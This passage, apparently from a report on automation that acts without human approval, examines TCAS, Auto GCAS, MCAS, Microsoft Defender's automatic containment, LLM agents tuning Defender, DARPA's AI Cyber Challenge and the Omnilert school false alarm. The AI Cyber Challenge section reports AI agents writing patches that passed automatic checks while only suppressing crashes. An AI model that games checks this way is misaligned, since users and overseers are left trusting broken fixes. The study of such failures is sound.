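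Both TCAS units had worked, and their advisories were compatible. The controller's plan would probably also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, so the rules most needed a single authority that everyone would follow. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) recounts that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities decided that TCAS takes precedence. That choice makes technical sense because TCAS updates every second, while ground radar takes 4 to 10 seconds, and only TCAS can match its instruction to the one in the other cockpit.

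Under current rules, a controller who hears that a pilot is responding to an advisory must stop trying to change the flight path, and is no longer responsible for separating the aircraft involved. If an instruction from the ground contradicts the advisory, the pilot answers "Unable, TCAS RA". However, the controller usually learns of an advisory only when a busy pilot finds time to report it. Some countries now send advisories to controllers' screens automatically, but the message can arrive several seconds late.

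Engineers also changed the TCAS software. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory, but did not do so in some cases where both aircraft were moving in the same vertical direction at nearly the same height. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, version 7.1 added reversal logic for these "vertical chases", which can arise when one crew flies against its advisory. Europe made version 7.1 compulsory in December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. Until then, a crew that flew against its advisory could leave the other aircraft worse off than if the crew's own aircraft had carried no TCAS, because the coordination message had ruled out half of the other aircraft's options. EUROCONTROL warns that inappropriate responses can still have that effect.

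### What radar recordings show about pilots' responses

The priority rule helps only if pilots follow the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, checked compliance for EUROCONTROL using twelve months of radar recordings from the busy airspace over western and central Europe. An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground, so they could compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and include 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft received an advisory.

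Advisories are rare for any one pilot. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) puts the rate at one every 6,567 flight hours, calculated from the first edition of the study. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see one about every eight years.

The main method is to measure the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. Drozdowski (2020), in *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*, gives the example of an advisory to climb at 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute. With a margin for error, the advisory counts as followed if the aircraft is climbing at 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute. A slower climb counts as too weak, a faster one as excessive, and a continued descent as flying in the opposite direction. The study repeated the measurement at twelve seconds for advisories that lasted that long.

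| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, counted as not followed | 24% | 17% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The most alarming figure, that pilots flew a third of advisories in the opposite direction, is also the least reliable. About nine in ten of those cases were responses to "level off" advisories. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues this advisory, a pilot who reacts exactly as assumed in the TCAS design will start after five seconds and need about four more to stop the climb. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 feet per minute, so a method that ignores its earlier climb rate can misclassify a correct response as an opposite one.

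After experts raised this kind of objection, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method, which gives pilots credit for changing their vertical speed at the rate TCAS assumes. They found that after eight seconds 55% were following the advisory, 31% were responding too weakly, 9% were not responding and 1% were moving the wrong way. The 2020 article had described the opposite responses to "level off" as increases in vertical speed, but with the second method they found only one such case among 759. They acknowledge that their first method may count too many opposite responses and call for onboard recordings to settle the matter.

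Advisories to climb or descend demand the most from the pilot, and pilots flew no more than a third of them correctly, whichever method and delay the researchers used. Under the second method, about a quarter of the pilots told to climb had not measurably responded after eight seconds.

All these figures have other limits. The radar picks up an advisory with a delay, so the eight-second measurement may have been taken up to eleven seconds after the pilot heard it. "Too weak" covers both a pilot who climbs at 1,100 feet per minute and one who barely moves. The researchers did not study the pilots' reasons, although many pilots had admitted in an earlier survey that they often do not follow advisories.

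One likely reason is that many advisories seem unnecessary. TCAS does not detect that an autopilot is about to level off at its assigned altitude, so it may issue an advisory when two aircraft are correctly approaching neighbouring levels at high speed. About 65% of the advisories in the study were of the "level off" type. In more than two thirds of all European advisories, the aircraft still have their required separation when the advisory comes. Pilots cannot tell in the cockpit which advisories are unnecessary. By the expected-value criterion they should follow every advisory, because a needless manoeuvre does little harm, while failing to avoid a collision may kill hundreds of people.

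The study has only weak evidence on how much poor responses reduce safety. In close encounters with a "descend" advisory, the aircraft passed each other with an average vertical gap of 407 feet when the pilot followed it (four cases), 295 feet when the response was too weak (twelve cases) and 60 feet when the response was in the opposite direction (two cases). Flying without resolution advisories is a smaller problem and easier to measure. In two weeks of airline flights, 1.4% had no working TCAS for more than five minutes, and another 0.6% had it in a mode that gives no resolution advisories.

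### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus developed AP/FD TCAS, a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. FD stands for flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* explains that the function arms automatically at the traffic advisory and takes over vertical guidance at the resolution advisory. It aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the permitted range, so the pilots can easily see that it is complying. By specification, it starts within three to five seconds and uses no more than a quarter of g. Once the aircraft are clear of each other, it returns towards the selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

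The pilots can leave the autopilot on and check that it reaches the right vertical speed, fly the manoeuvre by hand with the flight director, or return to the ordinary procedure at any time. They still have to tell the controller and manage the flight path afterwards. But if they do nothing, the autopilot now flies the manoeuvre, so their role in it is reduced from performing it to deciding whether to override it.

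In Airbus's analysis of more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft, crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. The function is standard on those two types, but when Airbus last counted, it was active on just over 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft. Many of the others already had the necessary equipment, and the airline only had to activate the function. Airbus also sells a function that acts earlier. If a traffic advisory sounds when the aircraft is near its assigned altitude, this function slows the climb or descent to avoid triggering a "level off" advisory from TCAS.

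Simulations support the case for automatic responses. The 2011 *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, produced for SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme, used models of encounters, pilots and altimeter errors to estimate the effect on all types of aircraft that carry TCAS. Automatic responses brought significant safety benefits if they began within four seconds, whatever share of aircraft had the function. The simulations also combined an autopilot that responds after two seconds with a version of TCAS that issues its first advisory three seconds later than usual. As with automatic car brakes, the faster response makes the later start possible, and the combination further reduced conflict with air traffic control.

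Such models can't show when a pilot will switch the function off. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested airline pilots in a simulator, flying in a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth under a controller's direction, and urged them to use their best judgement. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs. Automatic execution made full compliance more common, but it greatly reduced the share of the time that pilots complied with crossing climbs, advisories that take the aircraft up through the other aircraft's altitude.

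In a crossing climb, the pilot has to let the autopilot fly towards the other aircraft's altitude, which looks wrong from the cockpit and could lead many pilots to take over. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reports that in an earlier experiment pilots let the autopilot fly the advisory in 83% of runs. Those who disconnected it had generally received confusing guidance from TCAS and conflicting instructions from the controller. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) likewise found that pilots disengaged the function in some of the situations where pilots flying by hand had historically not complied.

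Automatic execution therefore mainly corrects slow, weak or clumsy flying. It helps much less when a pilot thinks the advisory is wrong, because the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot. At Überlingen, a controller's instruction contradicted the TCAS advisory, so it is hard to say whether AP/FD TCAS would have prevented the collision. It would at least have started the Tupolev climbing while the crew decided what to do.

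In the simulator experiments, the automatic manoeuvre also created a new problem by in effect erasing the earlier autopilot settings. Once clear of the conflict, pilots had trouble remembering which modes they had been using and which speed or altitude the controller had assigned.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot can faint in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. In 2014, after decades of development with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the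 wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would switch off a system that interrupted them. The system therefore waits until after an attentive pilot would have pulled up. By then the pilot is very likely unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the ground, so few activations are false alarms. The developers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes as a result.

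During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot fainted in a hard turn and his F-16 dived at full power. The instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS began to pull up below 9,000 feet, at more than 600 knots, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. By 2019 the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least seven pilots. Saves like the one in Arizona are unusually good evidence that the system saves lives, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it. But the number of saves does not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed to act.

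### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman gives the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the 737 MAX, as an example of excessive automation. The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. MCAS counteracted this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilot.

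The original version of MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. Each activation could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected this with the switches on the control column and the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS acted again. It could repeat this any number of times.

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 20 degrees too high. The crew corrected MCAS more than twenty times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, as a third pilot in the cockpit had suggested. Boeing then reminded airlines of that procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 followed it on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by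 hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing only the tail movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments disagree, so the crews had several apparent problems to understand at once.

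### What separates the successes from the failure

Although they differ in other ways, all three systems move an aircraft without waiting for the pilot's consent, so the level of automation cannot explain why MCAS failed.

| | AP/FD TCAS | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After a traffic advisory, then a resolution advisory | When a recovery can hardly wait any longer | When one sensor shows a steep angle |
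| How far it goes | To a vertical speed just inside the advised range | One roll and pull-up | Up to 2.5 degrees of tilt at a time, with repeats |
| What the pilot knows | Voice and display announce it, and pilots train for it | The display shows it, and pilots train for it | Nothing announced it, and the manual did not describe it |
| How the pilot stops it | Disconnects the autopilot | Overrides it with the stick or switches it off | Has to work out what is wrong, then cuts the power to the tail's motor |

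The best-known fault of MCAS is its reliance on a single sensor, but the lack of a limit on how many times it could act is what made the sensor error fatal. If it had acted only once, the Lion Air crew would probably have survived, given how many times they corrected MCAS's actions. TCAS also depends on information it cannot fully check, since the other aircraft's altitude comes from that aircraft's own transponder, and a wrong altitude can produce a wrong advisory. The consequences are usually mild, because a correct response to an advisory rarely takes an aircraft more than a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude.

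Boeing's redesign supports the same conclusion. The version that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020 compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can never move the tail too far for the pilot to hold the nose up with the control column. Pilots also receive simulator training on it. Boeing kept the function, which can still act without the pilot's consent. Because the company made all these changes together, we cannot tell from the redesign which of them would have been enough.

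Pilots had a veto in all three systems, but using it required very different levels of understanding. A pilot who distrusts AP/FD TCAS can disconnect the autopilot without knowing what is wrong. The pilots on the first Lion Air flight had to work out that a pair of switches would stop an unexplained movement of the tail, and they needed a third person's help.

### New equipment and new threats

European regulators approved a successor to TCAS, ACAS Xa, in March 2025. It chooses advisories from a table that engineers compute in advance by assigning penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals, which makes those judgements more explicit than they are in the rules of TCAS. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes it as fully compatible with TCAS and expected to give fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. But in April 2025 EUROCONTROL noted that AP/FD TCAS was not yet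 available for aircraft with ACAS Xa, so an airline that switched from AP/FD TCAS to ACAS Xa would need its pilots to fly the manoeuvres themselves again.

Neither system gives resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a manoeuvre could drive an aircraft into the ground or distract the crew during landing. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS had announced "Traffic, traffic" to the airliner's crew about 20 seconds earlier, but because of this limit it could not issue a resolution advisory.

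A week before that collision, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a warning that false radio signals can make non-existent aircraft appear to TCAS and may trigger resolution advisories. Researchers had shown this in a laboratory. The agency considered an attack outside the laboratory unlikely, but there was no fix. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching the same Washington airport received alerts about aircraft that were not there. The alerts were later attributed at a Senate hearing to government tests of counter-drone equipment. According to EUROCONTROL, interference with satellite navigation can also stop TCAS from issuing resolution advisories, because it can cause false terrain warnings, which suppress the advisories until ten seconds after the warnings stop.

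The designers of TCAS guarded mainly against failures and slow pilots, and the system does not verify who sent the replies it receives. On most aircraft, a pilot still has to carry out a false advisory triggered by fake replies. With AP/FD TCAS, the aircraft begins to climb or descend within a few seconds unless the pilot intervenes, and the pilot has no quick way to tell that the other aircraft does not exist. The main protection is then that the manoeuvre is small, although in crowded airspace even a few hundred feet can bring the aircraft closer to a real one.

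## Automatic containment of cyber attacks

An intruder who has taken over one office computer usually wants something stored elsewhere, such as customer records, and has to move through the network to reach it. Defenders can stop this movement by disconnecting the computer or suspending the account the intruder is using. In automatic containment, security software does this without first getting human approval. Containment software faces attackers every day who can study it and adapt, whereas collision avoidance systems rarely face a deliberate attack.

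### Why security teams delegate

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer they compromise to another one. For criminal groups, the average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest intruder needed 27 seconds. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. If an analyst needs ten minutes to notice an alert and twenty to investigate it, the average intruder will have reached another computer before the analyst finishes.

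Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which might deploy ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the median time before this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's malicious software straight away. Hand-offs featured in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that carried out the investigations, and CrowdStrike both sell protection against such attacks and can count only the intrusions they see.

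AI speeds up the individual steps of an attack. SANS, a security training and research institute, estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and spread through networks about 47 times as fast as people. But in one attack that SANS discusses, an AI agent that issued about 20,000 commands took four days to go from its first reconnaissance to the full attack. A defender who had noticed the reconnaissance would have had plenty of time to respond.

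Attacks are hard to notice because security teams receive so many alerts. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of them from real attacks. At one minute per alert, a team would need 400 hours to read 24,000 alerts, and would find two or three from real attacks. The FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01* advises organisations to decide before an attack which protections may act automatically, because a response that waits for the usual approvals may come after the intruder has finished.

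### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that contains attacks. Microsoft divides the feature's work into three stages, the first of which is correlating signals. Suppose an employee clicks a link in an email, someone signs in to her account from an unfamiliar place, and a program on her computer starts reading stored passwords. Each event could be harmless, and different products record them. Defender combines them into a single incident. Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence, as with the repeated signals in the login example.

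Defender then identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls and is using to spread. This step is separate from detecting the attack, so the software may correctly detect an intruder in the network but identify the wrong employee's account as compromised.

In the last stage, Defender chooses a response and carries it out. The main responses leave different routes open to the attacker, so Microsoft recommends combining action against the device with action against the user.

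| Action | What it blocks | What an intruder may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate device | Nearly all the device's network traffic, except to security services and any others the customer exempts | Use a stolen account from another device |
| Contain user | The account's access to devices that Defender protects | Use the account elsewhere, since it stays active in the company's directory |
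| Disable user | The account itself, in the directory | Run malicious code already on a device |

This is level 7 on the ten-level scale because Defender acts and then informs the security team, with a yellow banner and a tag on the incident. Administrators can set an automation level for each group of devices. Attack disruption can still act without manual approval under the setting called "semi", though an administrator might take the name to mean that someone must approve each action (level 5). Setting a group to "no automated response" excludes it from attack disruption, but Microsoft advises doing this only for a limited number of devices.

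Device isolation is the newest of these actions, and Microsoft began previewing it in May 2026. Microsoft gives the example of an attack on the direct-selling company QNET, in which a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender took the computer offline 128 seconds later, without needing any action from QNET's security team. It took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose isolation, 14 seconds to start the response and 12 seconds to complete it.

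Most of the delay therefore came from deciding. Defender could presumably decide faster on less evidence, but it would then make more mistakes. Designers of automatic car brakes face the same trade-off. An intruder as fast as the one in CrowdStrike's 27-second case would have reached another computer before Defender acted. The 128 seconds also start at the first alert, so they exclude any time between the opening of the file and that alert. Microsoft's timeline places the opening between 08:30 and 09:22.

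The QNET case shows that the function can work quickly. It is weaker evidence of a benefit than the F-16 recovery over Arizona, because nobody can know how far the intruder would have got before an analyst stepped in. Microsoft also chose the case to promote its product.

### What a precision of 99% means

Defender automatically isolates a device only when its verdict meets a threshold that Microsoft says it maintains at 99% precision. Precision is the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks, which is the same as the probability of danger given a response (only 1.9% in the login example). Microsoft measures it on data from customers' networks and tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely. If the figure holds, about one detection in 100 is a mistake, which is impressive in a field where most alarms are false.

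Precision does not measure how many attacks the software misses. If a company suffers 1,000 attacks, software that contains 99 of them and one harmless device has a precision of 99%, as does software that contains 990 of them and ten harmless devices. The first lets 901 attacks continue, and the second lets ten. A vendor can raise precision by having its software act only on the most obvious attacks. Misses are also harder to count, because undetected attacks do not appear in the records. Prinos and Brush cite a 2021 test of eleven commercial products against four elaborate attack scenarios, in which most products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

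Precision also counts every error equally, though the one mistake in 100 might disconnect a trainee's laptop for an hour or suspend the account that a factory's control software depends on. Because it measures only whether detections are correct, it does not count the innocent people's accounts that Defender suspends when it correctly detects an attack but misjudges its extent.

If Defender acted only when the chance of a real attack was at least 99%, it would suit a company that considered a wrongful containment 99 times as bad as failing to contain a real attack. Few companies facing ransomware would weigh the two errors that way. However, an alert below the threshold can still go to an analyst, so the company may lose only time by not acting automatically. Microsoft also acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to let software act because it can disrupt the business. A few wrongful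 suspensions of senior managers' accounts could lead a customer to switch the function off, much as fighter pilots would have switched off an Auto GCAS that interrupted them.

### Limits and reversal

Microsoft limits this automatic isolation to devices involved in the incident, and currently to workstations rather than servers. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, isolation also ends automatically after a defined period. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that security staff can release a device earlier, or re-enable a user's account, by clicking on the device or account in the incident view.

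The time limit determines what happens if nobody responds. If a company has no security staff at weekends and an isolation ends on Saturday night, the intruder may regain control of the computer. Without a limit, an employee whose computer Defender isolated by mistake might be unable to work on Monday morning. Microsoft's overview mentions a time limit for isolating devices but none for disabling accounts, so a wrongly disabled account may stay disabled until someone notices.

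Reversal is also slower than the original action. Prinos and Brush could release isolated devices automatically between their tests, but had to release each contained user by hand. Manual release hardly matters for one account, but it would for several hundred. Someone with authority to reverse an action must also still be able to sign in.

### Mistaking the defence for the attack

CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts an incident that the security researcher Marcio Enriquez saw in the spring of 2025. A user entered a password on a fraudulent website. Defender detected this and within minutes disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts did not realise that Defender was imposing these restrictions, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and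 escalated the case to the company's security leadership as an emergency.

The containment had worked, but the company still had to deal with a false alarm that its own analysts had raised about a correct automatic action. The expected-cost comparison leaves out this kind of error because it counts only wrong decisions by whoever judges the original danger. Inagaki's proposed level between 6 and 7, at which a machine announces an action before taking it, might have prevented the confusion. At QNET, for example, Defender could have announced the isolation 26 seconds before completing it without slowing the response.

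### When an attacker triggers the containment

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) argues that an attacker could make containment software shut a company out of its own systems. Many websites have long had a simpler version of this weakness. If a site locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock out the account's owner.

To test the idea, Enriquez built a network with 18 user identities and simulated enough signs of an attack to push Defender past its confidence threshold. Defender disabled all 18 identities, including the local domain administrator, which controls the network's users and computers, so nobody could access the domain. CSO Online also quotes Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, who warns that attackers can use poorly configured containment to disable administrators' accounts and delay the response to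 the real attack.

The test used one small network, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would succeed against a large company with carefully chosen settings. It does show that high precision offers no protection against an attacker who wants to be detected. Someone really was behaving like an attacker on the network, so a reviewer might well count Defender's detections as correct.

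The result also shows why error rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to the worst case. If accidental errors disabled each account with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of losing all 18 at once would be one in 10³⁶. Accidents are seldom fully independent, but an adversary can deliberately cause the same error in every account at the worst possible time.

Microsoft did not comment on the paper itself, but in a reply to CSO Online it recommended keeping attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" in attacks where a few more minutes can do serious damage. It added that administrators can tune the automation by device group, exclude particular users, devices or network addresses, and reverse any action.

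Microsoft is probably right about switching the function off altogether, at least for a company with nobody on duty at night. Exclusions are a weaker answer to Enriquez. If the company excludes its administrators, an attacker can no longer use Defender to lock them out, but Defender also won't contain an administrator's account that an intruder has stolen. Microsoft itself advises against exclusions because they can make the protection less effective.

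Enriquez instead calls for safeguards based on an identity's privileges and the effect on the whole system. Disabling any one of the 18 identities may have been reasonable, but disabling all of them had the effect of an attack. A company could, for instance, let Defender disable a few accounts automatically but require approval to disable more, or to disable the last working administrator. Such a limit would belong in the software's action envelope, the class of actions it may take on its own. The original MCAS lacked a similar limit.

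Fast containment also does little against intruders who go unnoticed, since it begins only after a detection. Mandiant found that the median time intruders remained undetected rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs. Some intruders hid in network-edge equipment, which typically lacks standard monitoring.

Intruders also adapt to defences. If containment stops fast attacks, some will work more slowly, and those who learn which behaviour triggers containment can avoid or imitate that behaviour. Error rates that a company measured accurately can therefore be wrong a month later, even if the software hasn't changed.

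### Testing AI agents on a commercial product

Some researchers want AI agents to configure defences as well as respond to attacks. They have mostly tested such agents in simulators or with open-source security tools, which follow rules that an operator sets. Prinos and Brush instead used Defender. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attack tool they used.

Their laboratory network had eight machines. After each simulated attack, a language-model agent received a record of what the attack tool had done and how Defender had responded. The agent then chose which of Defender's optional blocking rules to switch on, and the attack tool ran again. A budget limited the agent's choices, based on how much work each change would cause a real company. Prinos and Brush ran four trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four with a smaller security model from Cisco. In six of the eight, the agents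 settled on the same three rules.

The agents' rules made only 51 of the 4,758 blocks that Defender logged across all trials. Defender's own automatic containment made the other 4,707. Its share of the blocks in each trial ranged from 28.6%, in a trial with only seven blocks, to 100%. Counting only the total would therefore credit the agents with blocks that Defender made by itself. The rules' true share is probably somewhat larger than the logs show, because Defender reports their blocks at most once an hour for each running program.

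Defender's behaviour also changed during the study. On 18 May, before an agent had changed any settings, automatic containment blocked 111 actions. Two days later, it blocked 991 with the same network and settings. Alerts left over from earlier attacks may explain part of the increase, since they raise Defender's estimate of the risk. The researchers later began clearing these alerts between runs, and the starting counts fell to 2 and 71. However, Defender started recording new kinds of blocks during the study, which suggests the product itself was changing.

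When Defender contained anyone, it was essentially always the same user, whose account the attack tool had used to get in. The tool kept using other accounts, including administrators'. In Enriquez's test, the same product disabled every account. The results do not contradict each other, because the networks, settings and types of action differed, but a company could hardly have predicted either result from a precision of 99%.

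These findings help explain why results from simulations transfer poorly to real companies. In a simulator, the defence normally changes only when the agent changes it, so researchers can attribute a better result to the agent's choice. A commercial product also takes actions automatically, and its vendor may update it overnight. Its logs are designed for working analysts and can mislead researchers. One rule against password theft fired 55 times while the attack tool made 370 attempts, but it fired mostly on Windows' own routine processes, so the count overstates how often it responded to the attack.

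The laboratory was far simpler than a company. It had no employees who could complain about a blocked program, so the study could not measure how much work would be lost because of the agents' rules. It also does not settle how good the agents are, because Prinos and Brush tested only one vendor's product against one attack tool. They present the study mainly as a way of evaluating agents.

### Finding and repairing flaws without human help

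Containment limits an attack that has already begun, whereas DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether machines could remove the flaws that make attacks possible. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that made the program fail, for example by crashing. It could then submit a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

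According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. That is 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those found, although the announcement in one place gives 68% as the share of those found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later put that number at 25, with patches for 12. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152.

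Operating without people was itself difficult. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the competition, and their teams were not allowed to restart them. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably.

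A more serious concern is that patches can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the same flaws, together with the inputs that triggered them. Automatic checks tested whether each patched program still worked and no longer failed on those inputs. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Among the competing systems, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100%.

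A faulty patch can do damage without any attacker, and finding flaws faster does not make the repairs easier to check. In *A failure of implementation*, Forlini (November 2026) reported that IT teams were rushing to fix flaws AI had uncovered, and that some of their patches were causing system failures.

The competition's final also had no adversary to move the planted flaws or study the patches for ways around them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions could let systems attack one another's patches, which would be a harder and more realistic test.

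One advantage of patching over containment is that a person often has time to approve the result. If a company's own system finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, taking a day to review the patch adds little risk. The delay becomes much more dangerous once someone publishes a working demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Of the exploitation of such flaws that CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026, 88% took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release.

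## Weapon detection, air defence and the use of force

A company can reconnect a computer that its software isolated by mistake, but nobody can undo a shooting. Where a machine's judgement may lead to force against people, a person can usually intervene before force is used. How well this protects people depends on what that person knows and whether anyone acts on their decision.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

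The US company Omnilert sells software that searches security camera footage for guns. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in its public schools in 2023. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. The software sends an alert, and trained staff in the district's safety office check the image. If they validate the alert, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nothing further should happen. The software reaches at most level 4 on the ten-level scale, because it can only suggest that someone has a gun.

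On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. According to the district's timeline, the human check took no more than two minutes, but the police still came.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
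| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police drew their guns on the student. A lawsuit on behalf of him and three friends alleges that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

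The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Anyone doing this on a phone could easily miss the second text message, which cancelled the alert. The principal noticed it only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

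The notification went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. The police were supposed to come only if the safety office approved, but any one recipient who missed the cancellation could set off an armed response. If each of the fifteen had a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert, officers would respond to about 15 of every 1,000 cancelled alerts, however accurate the reviewers were. A human check prevents false alarms only if the person who acts receives its result or cannot act without it.

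The reviewers' work matters a great deal because staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. But the officers who came to Kenwood were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that left out the report's doubtful origin and its rejection by three people.

In November, the district retrained its administrators and its partners in the police department. It also reminded school police officers of the after-hours procedure and told principals to take concerns to its central office. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and the use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district said it had trained principals before it switched the system on, but investigators could not verify this because they received no attendance records.

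Training makes the same mistake less likely, but the principal must still notice the cancellation. The Lawyers' Committee proposes sending cancellations automatically to the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. At Kenwood, this would probably have stopped the police response even though the principal missed the message.

The investigators found no racial bias, reasoning that the software responds to objects and movement and does not consider race. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes bias played a part. The investigators' reasoning does not rule out bias, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Checking for this would require comparing false alarm rates across groups.

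The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that Omnilert's human reviewers saw the image first and forwarded it. If so, one human check failed before another succeeded. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026), says the students must prove a direct link between the product and the harm. In her view, the later actions of school staff and police do not necessarily cancel out any negligence by the company.

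### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them by characteristics such as their flight path and whether they answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew sees a symbol for each object's type. In one mode the crew decides whether to launch a missile, while in another the system launches by itself unless they stop it.

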